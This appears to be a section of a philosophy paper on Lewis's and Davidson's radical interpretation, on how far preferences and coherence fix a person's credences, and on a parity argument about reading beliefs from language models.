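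The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spelled this out with decision theory, which he regarded as a systematic statement of common sense, not a scientific discovery. What Karl does at a given time should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could do then. Suppose he picks some of the mushrooms and eats them. Let the utility of eating a harmless mushroom be 10, that of eating a poisonous one −50, and that of going without 0. If Karl's credence that they are poisonous is 0.03, eating them has an expected utility of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 50 = 8.2, which is better than going without. If his credence is 0.93, the expected utility is 0.07 × 10 − 0.93 × 50 = −45.8, and he would be foolish to eat them.

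This calculation assumed that Karl wants to stay well. Stalnaker (2004) notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that almost any beliefs can make sense of a person's behaviour if we adjust the desires to match. A Karl who wanted to be ill, and was fairly sure that the mushrooms were poisonous, would also eat them. The charity principle counts against that reading because it requires Karl's basic values to be roughly like ours.

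Coherence is a precondition of rationalization, not one of the six constraints. Karl's attitudes must be "coherent enough" for a comparison of expected utilities to make sense. As Elliott emphasizes, Lewis never held that the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl as rational as possible. According to common sense, people are fairly rational but often fall short, so an interpretation that gave Karl flawless probabilities might fit that view worse than one that gave him a few ordinary muddles.

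### The constraints on language

The principle of truthfulness relates Karl's attitudes to the meanings of his sentences. Lewis thought that a community speaks a language by maintaining a convention of truthfulness in it. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, then Karl should want to avoid saying it unless a lion is present, and he should come to believe that one is present when he hears it. He should also believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect otherwise. An interpreter who took "Ionlay!" to mean that it is raining would have trouble explaining why Karl climbs the nearest tree when he hears it.

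The principle of generativity applies only to the meanings. The interpreter must be able to specify the truth conditions of Karl's sentences with a finite set of rules, preferably fairly simple and uniform ones. The kind of truth theory Davidson proposed for Tala's language would meet this requirement, as would some other kinds of grammar. The principle counts against a theory on which "Ionlay!" is about lions on weekdays and tigers on Sundays.

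Under the manifestation principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in his speech, so the sentences he could be brought to say should mostly express things he strongly believes. Lewis made an exception for when Karl has a special reason for deception or secrecy. The interpreter therefore needs some idea of what Karl wants before she can take him at his word. Anyone who simply asks a language model what it believes faces the same difficulty.

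Finally, the triangle principle requires Karl's attitudes to be the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours. If "Ionlay!" is true in the same conditions as "A lion is present", then Karl can't have 0.9 confidence in what the Pig Latin sentence expresses and 0.2 confidence in what the English one expresses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* extends the point to different interpreters. If an English speaker and an Italian speaker both correctly interpret a German's remark about snow, they should ascribe the same belief to him.

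Lewis warned that the six constraints overlap, that some may be redundant and that he may have missed others.

### Where Lewis and Davidson begin

Lewis also reconstructed how an interpreter who followed Davidson would solve the problem. She first uses charity to give Karl a provisional set of reasonable beliefs. She uses these to set aside occasions when he might be lying, and infers from the rest of his speech which of his own sentences he believes. She then adjusts his beliefs and the meanings of his sentences together, balancing charity against the need for simple rules. She works out his desires last, from his behaviour as a whole. If the result changes her view of when he might be lying, she repeats the later steps until nothing changes.

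Lewis preferred almost the opposite order. His interpreter begins with everything Karl has perceived and done, and uses charity and rationalization to work out all his beliefs and desires. At this stage, she treats his speech as behavior like any other. She then uses truthfulness and generativity to work out what his sentences mean. His beliefs as expressed in his own language follow by the triangle principle, and the manifestation principle needs no separate step.

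Lewis objected that the other method puts too much weight on speech. It uses Karl's actions to work out his desires but not to check his beliefs, and it ignores that language is a social practice. He suspected that the part of the problem Davidson concentrated on might have many solutions by itself, even if the whole problem has few.

The complaint fits Davidson's early papers better than his work as a whole. Lewis acknowledged that Davidson regarded the method as only a sketch. Davidson's interpreter can also use actions to check beliefs, as in the example of Tala stepping around the puddles. The more lasting disagreement is over whether beliefs and desires come before meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis treated them as basic, whereas Davidson gave them no such priority.

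Even so, Lewis didn't insist on his own order. If no part of the problem could be solved separately, the mighty knower could try every combination of attitudes and meanings and keep those that fit the constraints best. This would be hopeless in practice, but Lewis wanted to know only which interpretations are correct.

### Karl and others of his kind

Lewis (1983) reprinted the paper nine years later in *Philosophical Papers* and added a postscript saying that he had stated the problem too individualistically. If Karl is a human being, the interpreter should look for the best general scheme for interpreting human beings, not the best interpretation of Karl alone. The scheme assigns beliefs and desires to a person on the basis of his total physical state at a time. Karl has whatever beliefs that scheme assigns him, even if another interpretation would make better sense of him in isolation.

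Lewis's example was a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In working calculators of this type, a hardware state S has the causal role of storing the number 6099241494 in register 17. One calculator leaves the factory with a defect, so that it can enter S but S does not play its normal role. Lewis held that S still stores the number in this calculator because that is what S does in the 58C generally, although someone who examined only this calculator would have no reason to say so. In the same way, Karl might believe that he is a fool by being in the state that normally plays the role of that belief in human beings, even though it plays a different role in him.

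Lewis presented this as a compromise. It seems that a belief can occasionally fail to play its role, but also that what Karl believes should depend on Karl and not on other people. The scheme allows such failures but keeps them rare, because a state that usually failed to play a belief's role wouldn't be that belief.

The compromise depends on what Karl's kind is, and Lewis admitted that this may have no definite answer. If different choices lead to conflicting interpretations, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. A language model's kind is no easier to settle. It might be every running copy of the same model, every version that developers have made from it by further training, or language models in general. Copies of a model resemble the calculators, since they have the same parameters and can enter the same states. Separately trained models don't match in this way, and a pattern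 of activations that has a role in one may have no counterpart in another. Lewis thought human brains might also differ so much from one another that Karl's kind would contain only Karl and the ways he might have been.

In a second postscript, Lewis clarifies that the beliefs in Ao are beliefs in a narrowly psychological sense, the kind that are "in the head" and govern behaviour. Pierre, for example, has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. The city is London, so we say that Pierre believes London is pretty. If his informants had been talking about Bristol, we would say that he believes Bristol is pretty, although nothing in his head would be different. Lewis's interpretation assigns Pierre the same beliefs in both cases. The interpretation also includes beliefs that Karl has about himself as himself. Karl may think "I am a fool" and yet deny that Karl is one, if he has lost track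 of who he is.

The two postscripts are in some tension. Stalnaker observes that if Karl's beliefs depend on what happens in other people, they don't depend only on how things are inside Karl. He doubts that Lewis's theory can provide the wholly internal content that some philosophers want.

### Beliefs as inner states

Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are physical states inside a person that cause what the person does. The 1974 paper can give the impression that Karl's beliefs are just a pattern in how he behaves in response to evidence, but Elliott argues that this was never Lewis's considered view, and quotes a 1991 letter in which Lewis called the paper "too behaviouristic". The constraints describe, in a stylized way, the causal role that a state must typically have to be a particular belief. An interpreter assigns contents to these states to keep track of how they relate to one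 another, much as a physicist assigns numbers to temperatures.

Lewis agreed with interpretationists that a presumption of rationality is part of what belief is, and with representationalists that beliefs are real inner states. But he didn't assume that each belief has a separate sentence-like representation in the brain. As Stalnaker explains, Lewis's theory starts from what a person's states do and leaves open the medium in which the brain stores information. So, on this theory, the belief that bats can see may not correspond to a single detectable feature.

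A state's role includes what it would do in circumstances that never arise. In Elliott's example, Karl could fear clowns even if the circus never came to town. A principle that Lewis set out in 1983 makes this precise. If an interpreter assigns credences and utilities to one of Karl's states, then any evidence he might receive should put him into a state with the updated credences, and he should act in the way that is best given those credences and his utilities.

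The principle separates two readings of Karl's meal that fit his actual behaviour equally well. On the ordinary reading, he wants to stay well and has a credence of 0.03 that the mushrooms are poisonous. On the perverse reading, he wants to be ill and has a credence of 0.93. Suppose he saw someone eat one and fall ill. On the ordinary reading, his credence would rise to about 0.62, eating another mushroom would have an expected utility of roughly −27, and he would stop. On the perverse reading, it would rise to more than 0.99, and he would help himself to more. P determines which he would do, even if nobody in the village ever falls ill. Charity already favoured the ordinary reading, but here the causal facts support it without any assumption that Karl's values are like ours.

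### Behaviour, physics and computation

Chalmers contrasts Davidson and Lewis by the facts they start from. Davidson's approach is a form of behavioural interpretation, in which the interpreter works from what the subject says and does and, as Tala's case shows, from what is happening around her. Lewis's is physical interpretation, which starts from physical facts. Chalmers adds a third kind, computational interpretation, for research on AI systems. For a neural network, it starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment.

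A researcher who looks inside a model uses a kind of evidence that was available to Lewis's interpreter but not to Davidson's. The facts in P cover every part of Karl and how each part affects the others. For a computer running a language model, P would determine all of the model's weights and activations. Someone who accepts Lewis's approach to people therefore has no reason to object to a method merely because it uses internal states.

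Researchers studying AI systems are in one respect much better placed than anyone studying Karl. As Chalmers points out, Lewis's problem isn't a real-life task with human subjects, largely because nobody has the necessary facts about their brains, but researchers can have almost complete knowledge of the algorithm an AI system is running. They can also rerun the model on different inputs to see what it would have done, which nobody can do with Karl. Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a system that would record a model's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. He notes that Lewis had already suggested a format for the entries: a subject, an attitude, a degree, a time and a proposition. Chalmers describes access to the algorithm only as a head start. A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), objects that if several interpretations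 satisfy the constraints equally well, there may be no unique log to record.

The computational facts also leave out the subject's environment. On many theories of content, whether a state is about water depends on whether the subject has been in contact with water or some other clear liquid. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter could add facts about the environment or settle for narrow contents such as "the clear liquid around here", which are like those Lewis assigned to Pierre.

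However, giving an interpreter facts about the brain doesn't remove the need for the constraints. All six concern how beliefs relate to evidence, desires, action and speech, and facts about Karl's brain matter because they show which of his states stand in those relations. Suppose a pattern in his brain responded to every statement and its negation with perfect coherence, and marked "These mushrooms are poisonous" as true. If that pattern and its counterpart in other people had no connection with what people had seen or what they went on to eat, Lewis would have no reason to call it Karl's belief. CCS uses the kind of internal evidence that Davidson excluded and Lewis allowed, but it tests that evidence only for coherence. To defend a CCS reading on Lewis's terms, a researcher would also have to show how the feature responds to the model's evidence and how the model uses the feature.

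## How far coherence settles what a person believes

Different sets of coherent beliefs can explain the same choices if the desires differ too. The parity reply relies on the claim that someone interpreting a person faces rival coherent readings, just as a researcher with a CCS probe does. Decision theorists have worked out precisely how far a person's preferences determine her credences. In the theory that Davidson and Lewis drew on, preferences usually don't determine them fully. An interpreter can rule out most of the rival readings, but only with assumptions about which beliefs and desires are reasonable.

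### From preferences to credences

Suppose Karl can choose between two bets. One pays him a goat if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays him a goat if it stays dry. If he picks the bet on rain, and a goat is worth the same to him in any weather, he must think rain is more likely. Varying the prizes shows how much more likely he thinks it is. If he would be equally happy with one goat for rain or two for dry weather, and two goats are worth twice as much to him as one, then his credence in rain is twice his credence in dry weather, which makes it 2/3.

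A representation theorem generalizes this reasoning, starting from conditions on a person's preferences, called axioms. One axiom is that if Karl prefers fish to eggs and eggs to mushrooms, he prefers fish to mushrooms. Another is that for any two alternatives, he either prefers one or is indifferent. According to the theorem, if his preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function on which he always prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. The probabilities are coherent by construction, so it is natural to read them as his credences. Frank Ramsey devised the first theorem of this kind in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954. In both theorems, only one probability function fits the preferences.

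This approach gets two unknowns, belief and desire, out of one kind of evidence, which seems to be just what a radical interpreter needs. But Davidson couldn't use Ramsey's version, because Karl would have to understand a description of the bets, so the interpreter would need to know his language already. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without bets. In Jeffrey's theory, probabilities and values both attach to propositions, including propositions about what Karl does, and the value of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be to him. Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem, and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) explains it and compares it with earlier models.

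Davidson replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences of the speaker's language. His interpreter observes which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, before knowing what any of them mean. Davidson argued that patterns in these preferences would reveal which expression means "not both", which can be used to define "not", "and" and "or". Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* (2002) reports that a meeting with the philosopher Stig Kanger in Oslo in 1979 led Davidson to improve his theory, but finds that serious difficulties remain. One is that Bolker's theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences.

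Lewis cited Jeffrey's book when he stated the rationalization principle, but didn't say why he chose it. Jeffrey's theory suits Lewis's project because it assigns degrees of belief and desire to the same propositions, as Lewis wanted to do for Karl.

### The same preferences with different credences

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Y can't both be true, then

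$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

Let P be Karl's probability function (not Lewis's set of physical facts), and let A be the proposition that a trader will visit the village tomorrow. Suppose Karl's preferences fit a credence of P(A) = 0.5 and values of 1 for A and −1 for not-A. The value of "A or not-A", which is certain to be true, is then 0.

Other pairs of functions fit his preferences equally well. For suitable numbers a, b, c and d, one can replace P and V with

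$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(cV(X) + d) \qquad V'(X) = \frac{aV(X) + b}{cV(X) + d}$$

The numbers have to meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, which ensures that V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V. Second, cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition with a positive probability, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, cV(X) + d must equal 1 when X is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities still sum to 1. Taking a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.4 meets all three conditions in this case and gives these results:

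| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trader comes (A) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| He doesn't come (not-A) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.3 | −1.67 |
| He comes or he doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the original reading, Karl thinks a visit is as likely as not. On the new one, which I will call the hopeful reading, he is fairly confident of a visit, but a visit would please him less and no visit would upset him more. These changes cancel out, because the probability of a visit multiplied by its value is 0.5 on both readings, and the probability of no visit multiplied by its value is −0.5 on both.

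The new probabilities are coherent because P′(X) equals cP(X)V(X) + dP(X), and by the averaging rule both terms add up over mutually exclusive propositions. Every preference stays the same, including those not in the table, because V′ rises whenever V does. Karl's possible actions are among the propositions, so if on one reading he would rather light a signal fire than stay in bed, he would on the other reading too.

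New evidence wouldn't distinguish the readings either, as long as Karl updates by conditionalization and his basic values stay fixed. If he learns that the road is flooded, he will rank lighting the fire and staying in bed by the values of "I light the fire and the road is flooded" and "I stay in bed and the road is flooded". The transformation preserves the order of these propositions too. Karl's mushroom meal was an easier case, because the ordinary and perverse readings predicted different behaviour once he saw someone fall ill.

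### How far the credences can move

The transformation can change Karl's credences only within limits. With d = 1, the second condition requires 1 + cV(X) to be positive for everything he gives a positive credence. If 1 and −1 were the extremes of his scale, c could be anything between −1 and 1, and his credence in the visit could be anything between 0 and 1. But most people care about some things far more than about a trader's visit. If Karl gives a value of −100 to the death of his family and 100 to some extraordinary good fortune, c has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so every reading that fits his preferences puts his credence in the visit between 0.495 and 0.505. His credences in the extreme events are much less constrained. For example, setting c to 0.005 would halve his credence in the death of his family.

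Karl's probabilities are unique if his values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any nonzero c would then make some probabilities negative, so c must be 0 and P′ is the same as P. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, distinguishes geometrically between the same two cases, one where the probabilities are unique and one where transformations like the one above produce alternatives. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, mention only the lack of an upper limit, which by itself would still allow a positive c. They also doubt that people have unlimited values, and see no reason why having beliefs would require them. Unlimited values are also problematic because they allow a gamble to have an infinite expected value, and some theorists consider such values irrational.

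Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Jeffrey's theory often fails to settle even which of two propositions a person thinks more likely. This can happen, for example, if Karl's credence in the visit is 0.4 and he assigns a value of 1.5 to a visit and −1 to no visit. With c = 0.4, his credence in a visit becomes 0.64 and his credence in no visit falls from 0.6 to 0.36. If people hold a sentence true when their credence in it is above 0.5, Karl holds "The trader will come" true on one reading and its negation true on the other. This is a problem for Davidson in particular, because his interpreter was supposed to work out what Karl's words mean from the sentences Karl holds true, and Karl's preferences don't settle which sentences he holds true.

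However, their main example shows less than they intend. They compare having a successful career and snow in London with having one and snow in Copenhagen. If the person doesn't care where it snows, the two combinations have the same value. The transformation then multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so whichever was more likely stays more likely. The transformation can reverse the order only if she also cares where it snows.

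### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that interpretation based on any existing representation theorem faces a trilemma. It either leaves the person's beliefs underdetermined, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or uses information that the interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts. Jeffrey's theory leaves beliefs underdetermined, and each way of strengthening it leads to one of the other problems. They argue that the trilemma also applies to an interpreter who replaces Bolker's theorem with Savage's, which yields a unique probability function.

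Savage gets uniqueness by requiring many more preferences. He treats an act as a list that gives one consequence for each state the world might be in, and he assumes that people have preferences among all such lists, including "constant acts", which give the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later showed that two constant acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object even to two. Suppose Karl thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. A constant act would need to have the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Nobody could perform such an act, so nobody could observe Karl choosing it, and he may have no preference about it. Savage's method also requires the interpreter to know how Karl divides up states, acts and consequences.

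The strength of the objection to constant acts depends on how many things a person cares about. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, points out that if only two or three broad outcomes mattered to someone, there could well be a possible act that guaranteed each one. But most people care about many things, so he agrees that assuming such acts exist is a problem in their case.

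James Joyce suggests instead keeping Jeffrey's theory and adding facts about which propositions the person is more confident in. Together with her preferences, these can pick out one probability function. But they are facts about her beliefs, which the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. Someone might prefer learning that if there's chicken for dinner there will be white wine to learning that if there's beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer Karl chicken with wine or beef with beer and watch what he takes, but it's hard to see what choice would reveal a preference between the two conditionals. Davidson's use of sentences doesn't help here, because his method identifies only words like "and" and "not", which make the truth of a whole sentence depend only on the truth of its parts, and Bradley's "if" isn't such a word.

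Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that the prospects for a better theorem are bleak, though they don't claim to have proved that none exists. Axioms that everyone with beliefs satisfies have to be weak, and weak axioms allow too many readings. Their argument counts against anyone who wants to interpret a person from preferences alone, but it has less force against an interpreter who has other evidence.

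### Fitting a set of credences and having them

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg raised a more basic objection in 2011. A representation theorem proves that a person chooses as if she had certain credences, but not that she has them. For example, Karl might exactly follow a huge book of instructions left by his grandmother. His choices would fit his grandmother's credences, even about subjects on which he had no opinion. The theorem shows what he believes only if choosing in this way is part of what it is to have those beliefs, and representationalists reject that claim.

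Even when a person's preferences fix a unique probability function, they do so only given a rule for combining probabilities with utilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes several other rules that produce the same preferences. One lets the value of a goat depend on the weather. Suppose Karl has a credence of 0.5 in rain and values a goat at 1 whether or not it rains. He would make the same choices if he had a credence of 0.9 in rain but valued a goat at 5/9 on a wet day and 5 on a dry one, since 0.9 × 5/9 and 0.1 × 5 both equal 0.5.

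Another decision rule adds an attitude to risk. Suppose all of Karl's credences are squared, so that his credences in rain and in dry weather each fall from 0.5 to 0.25. They are now incoherent, because they sum to 0.5. But if he uses the square root of each credence as its weight when he makes decisions, he will choose just as before. A perfectly regular pattern of choices is therefore compatible with incoherent credences, as well as with more than one set of coherent ones.

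Some of the alternatives are harmless. Lyle Zynda pointed out that one could measure credence from 1 to 10 and change the rule for expected utility to match. On the view that *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends, this changes only the notation. Davidson hoped that the indeterminacy of interpretation was similarly superficial, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but the trader example shows that it isn't always. The original reading gives A and not-A the same credence, while the hopeful reading gives them 0.7 and 0.3. A change of scale can't turn the first reading into the second, because it would keep equal credences equal.

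### Bubble interpretations

Lewis gave his own argument that more than one set of beliefs can fit a person's evidence and choices. In Elliott's version, three possible worlds are alike in everything Karl ever experiences or does, and differ only in what happens on an island he never visits. On an ordinary reading, his credences in these worlds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their values to him are 3, 6 and 9. On a twisted reading, his credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the values are 7, 7 and 5. On both readings, the worlds have a total probability of 0.6 and a probability-weighted average value of 7. No evidence Karl could receive and nothing he could do would distinguish the three worlds, so he would act the same way on either reading after any course of experience, even though the readings differ in what he believes is happening on the island.

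In 2016, Robert Williams described a much stranger set of readings, which he called bubble interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson summarize them as readings on which a person gives very little credence to events outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about such events. One can build such a reading for Karl by grouping together the worlds that match in his experience and behaviour. Within each group, one moves nearly all the probability to a world with almost nothing beyond his surroundings and gives that world the group's average value. Suppose Karl regularly writes to his sister in another town. We would ordinarily say that he believes she exists and wants her to have his news. On the bubble reading, he believes that neither his sister nor the town exists and that letters simply turn up with her name on them, and he values putting envelopes in a box.

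Bubble Karl is perfectly coherent. His credences obey the probability axioms, he updates them by conditionalization, and he always does what has the highest expected utility. He is the human counterpart of the rival feature "true at world w", but is more troubling in one respect, because this reading fits not only the logical relations among Karl's beliefs but also everything Karl does.

Elliott argues that the underdetermination extends beyond remote islands. Karl's choice at a given moment shows at most which of his options he likes best, not how he ranks the rest. It may not show even that, because the options he thinks he has depend on what he believes. So evidence and choices don't settle all of Karl's preferences about his own actions, let alone the credences behind them.

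Facts about Karl's brain could help a little in choosing between readings. If the states that make up his beliefs are separate from those that make up his desires, we may be able to work out from the physical facts how he would act with the same beliefs and different desires. In the island example, the ordinary credences combined with the twisted values give an average of 6, and the twisted credences with the ordinary values give 4.5. These mixtures might lead to different choices, which would let us tell the readings apart. But another rival reading reverses the order of both lists, with credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3. Elliott shows that this test can't separate it from the ordinary reading, since the two differ only in which world gets which numbers.

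### Elliott's defence of Lewis

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott replies to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. On their account, the interpreter infers Karl's preferences from his choices and then uses the theorem to infer his beliefs and desires from them. Elliott thinks that both steps are mistaken and that Lewis took neither.

The step from preferences to beliefs confuses a decision theory with a theorem about it. Karl conforms to Jeffrey's theory if his preferences fit at least one pair of probability and value functions. The theorem's axioms require more, such as preferences over uncountably many propositions. The proof depends on those axioms, but Karl can conform to the theory without satisfying them. Nothing in common sense suggests that preferences alone determine what someone believes. Elliott traces that idea to mid-twentieth-century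 behaviourists, who hoped to reduce the mind to behaviour.

The step from choices to preferences assumes that Karl prefers whichever of two options he would choose if he had only those two. Elliott gives a counterexample in which Karl is on a cycle path and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, but he would rather keep going and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To test the second preference, we imagine that he can't change lanes. But he would have to discover that he can't, and he might then infer that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. His choice would then differ from his actual preference because his beliefs would have changed. Lewis asked instead what Karl would do if his evidence were different, which takes such changes into account.

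This defence answers the charge that Lewis's method doesn't apply to ordinary people, because Lewis required only that Karl be roughly rational. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the method is circular, since the interpreter can't use charity until she knows how Karl experiences his evidence and what he believed beforehand. According to Elliott, Lewis meant all of these to be settled together. For example, a state counts as an experience of something round partly because round things normally cause it, and partly because it leads to the beliefs and actions one would expect from someone who has seen something round.

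The defence doesn't remove the underdetermination. The original and hopeful readings of Karl agree about what he would do given any evidence, as do the ordinary and bubble readings, so asking Lewis's question about different evidence can't decide between the readings in either pair. Elliott accepts that fit with evidence and behaviour isn't enough. Lewis's solution was to add what he sometimes called principles of humanity, which favour some beliefs and desires over others that fit equally well.

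### Natural contents and reasonable beliefs

Charity already includes presumptions about Karl's basic desires, such as that he doesn't crave a saucer of mud for its own sake, and about what he finds plausible before he has any evidence. Lewis held that an interpreter should also prefer to ascribe beliefs and desires whose contents are built from more natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Green is more natural than "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Someone who has seen many green emeralds before that date has also seen many grue ones, but we should take her to expect the next one to be green. We should also take people to want a long life, rather than a long life if they weren't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were.

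Favoring natural contents rules out many perverse readings, but it doesn't help us choose between the readings of the trader. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, the probability functions that fit a person's preferences need not differ in naturalness. The original and hopeful readings are about the same trader and visit, and differ only in their numbers. Elliott regards naturalness as one factor among several, and not an essential one.

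The presumption about plausibility is more useful here. When c is positive, the transformation produces a hopeful reading, which raises Karl's credence in what he wants and lowers his credence in what he fears, whatever his evidence. If he has seen the trader come on about half of all market days, this reading makes him a wishful thinker, while his credence follows the evidence on the original reading. A negative c would make him a pessimist. The presumption therefore gives the interpreter a reason to prefer the original reading, though both readings are coherent and predict the same behaviour.

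The same presumption counts heavily against the bubble reading. A man who sees a road go over a hill, and gets letters from people who say they live beyond it, should think something is there. To reach the bubble reading's credences by conditionalization, Karl would have to start out almost certain that the world stopped at the edge of his surroundings. Charity counts against that starting point, as it did against near-certainty about an untried mushroom. In this case only charity counts against the reading, because no evidence Karl could receive would move him away from its credences.

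### What remains open

Lewis didn't expect the constraints to settle everything. He accepted that there may be several equally good ways to divide a sentence into meaningful parts. He also accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, different compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two complete interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes. If anyone proved that this could happen, he wrote, they would have proved only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

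This is a declaration of faith, and Lewis called it a credo. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to hope for further constraints that would settle what a person believes. They would accept some indeterminacy where the person's own attitudes are vague, but not where she has a definite belief. How serious the remaining indeterminacy is depends on the kind of belief.

The indeterminacy is probably small for everyday matters. The range of things Karl cares about limits how far his credence in the trader's visit can move, and the presumption against wishful thinking limits it further. It may be indeterminate whether his credence is 0.5 or 0.51, but few people have credences that exact. His credences are less determinate where the stakes are extreme, because his preferences constrain them less and because people do let hope and fear affect what they expect. They are also less determinate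 on remote subjects where reasonable people disagree given the same evidence, since charity then allows several starting points and Karl's behaviour may never show which was his. What he says may still help settle the matter, if the interpreter already understands his language.

The claim that people have rival coherent readings is therefore correct if the interpreter has only coherence and choices to go on, and it remains correct if she also knows how the person would respond to any evidence. Lewis's full set of constraints rules out the wild rivals and leaves mostly modest ones, though nobody has proved this, partly because Lewis said so little about what makes a belief or a desire reasonable. Coherence can't be what rules out bubble Karl, because he is as coherent as anyone could be.

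## The parity argument and the ways to resist it

Karl's neighbours see him writing to his sister and conclude that he believes she exists. They are right, although the bubble reading is also coherent and fits everything he does. On that reading, he doesn't believe that his sister or her town exists. The parity reply generalizes from cases like this one.

In full, the argument is:

1. People ascribe beliefs to one another from limited evidence, presuming that the other person is largely coherent and rational.
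2. However much of this evidence they have, more than one coherent ascription fits it.
3. Where more than one coherent ascription fits the evidence, nobody has identified what the subject believes.
4. So nobody has identified what any other person believes.
5. But people often do identify what others believe.
6. So premise 3 is false, and coherent rivals are not an objection in principle to reading beliefs from a language model.

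Premises 1 to 3 imply 4, which contradicts 5, so at least one of 1, 2, 3 and 5 is false. The parity argument is meant to show that premise 3 is false. A critic of probes who wants to keep premise 3 has to reject 1, 2 or 5, or narrow premise 3 so that it no longer applies to people.

### Where the premises come from

The argument combines claims that different philosophers have made for different purposes. Davidson and Lewis held premise 1, and so did Dennett in *True Believers* (1981), where he described a method of prediction he called the intentional strategy. An observer treats someone as a rational agent, works out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and predicts that she will act accordingly. For example, hardly anyone will believe a man who says he didn't know a gun was loaded if he was present, awake and able to see when someone loaded it. The observer starts by assuming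 perfect rationality and lowers the standard where necessary.

Lewis's island example and the results about preferences support premise 2 if the evidence consists of what a person perceives and does. Dennett also accepted premise 2. He thought a complex enough system may leave only one workable interpretation in practice, "but never in principle". However, if the evidence also includes presumptions about which beliefs and desires are reasonable, Lewis's credo commits him to rejecting the premise.

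It is harder to find anyone who holds premise 3 as it stands. Levinstein and Herrmann come close, but they wrote only that coherence properties *alone* can't guarantee success. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use a similar principle for another purpose. They assume that people have definite beliefs, and conclude that a theory of interpretation that doesn't rule out rival interpretations hasn't explained what makes those beliefs definite. So someone can accept all the considerations behind the parity argument and conclude that the theory of interpretation is at fault.

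Hardly anyone denies premise 5, and Dennett's examples show how much people achieve by relying on it. In one, Mrs Gardner talks on the telephone to someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. An observer using only physics would have to calculate every turn the car made and every collision it avoided to make the same prediction.

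Such predictions show that belief ascriptions track something real, but not which of two rival ascriptions is correct, because the bubble reading and the ordinary one predict the same observable behaviour. Premise 5 ultimately rests on common sense. People are surer that Karl believes in his sister than of any principle implying that nobody could know it.

### Evidence from one's own case

One way to resist the argument is to deny premise 1, on the grounds that people have much more to rely on than a presumption of rationality. Suppose Joe leaves the office just before his manager moves a meeting from room 2 to room 4. His colleague Mara wants to know which room he will go to. She imagines having left when he did, finds that she would still expect the meeting to be in room 2, and ascribes that belief to him. Philosophers call this simulation. Mara uses her own mind as a model of Joe's, which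 works because the two are alike. She also knows some of her own beliefs without interpreting herself, so she can see how beliefs and behaviour go together in at least one case.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend ascribing beliefs to chatbots but grant that people have "a lot more to go on" when they meet another human being. People know that they have minds themselves, and they can observe that the other person acts as they do and has a similar body. This extra evidence also counts against the bubble reading, because Karl's neighbours know that they themselves believe in distant towns, and he is like them in every other way they can observe.

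Nobody can use their own case like this to interpret a language model. Researchers also have few models whose beliefs they know independently and could use to check a probe. The nearest substitutes are models trained to hold a particular hidden belief, like those in Cooney's tests of lie detectors, and a sceptic can ask whether the training produced a belief or only the matching behaviour. Simulation also comes most easily with a chatbot, but it may be least trustworthy there. Shanahan (2022) warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* that as models get better at mimicking human language, people become more likely to overestimate how human-like they are.

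These are real differences, but they don't refute premise 1. When Mara puts herself in Joe's place, she assumes that he would draw roughly the conclusions she would draw from the same evidence. That assumption is very close to Lewis's principle of charity. If Joe's beliefs were wildly inconsistent, simulating him would give the wrong answer. So Mara still has to presume that Joe is largely rational. Her knowledge of human minds gives her a reason to presume this, which is consistent with premise 1.

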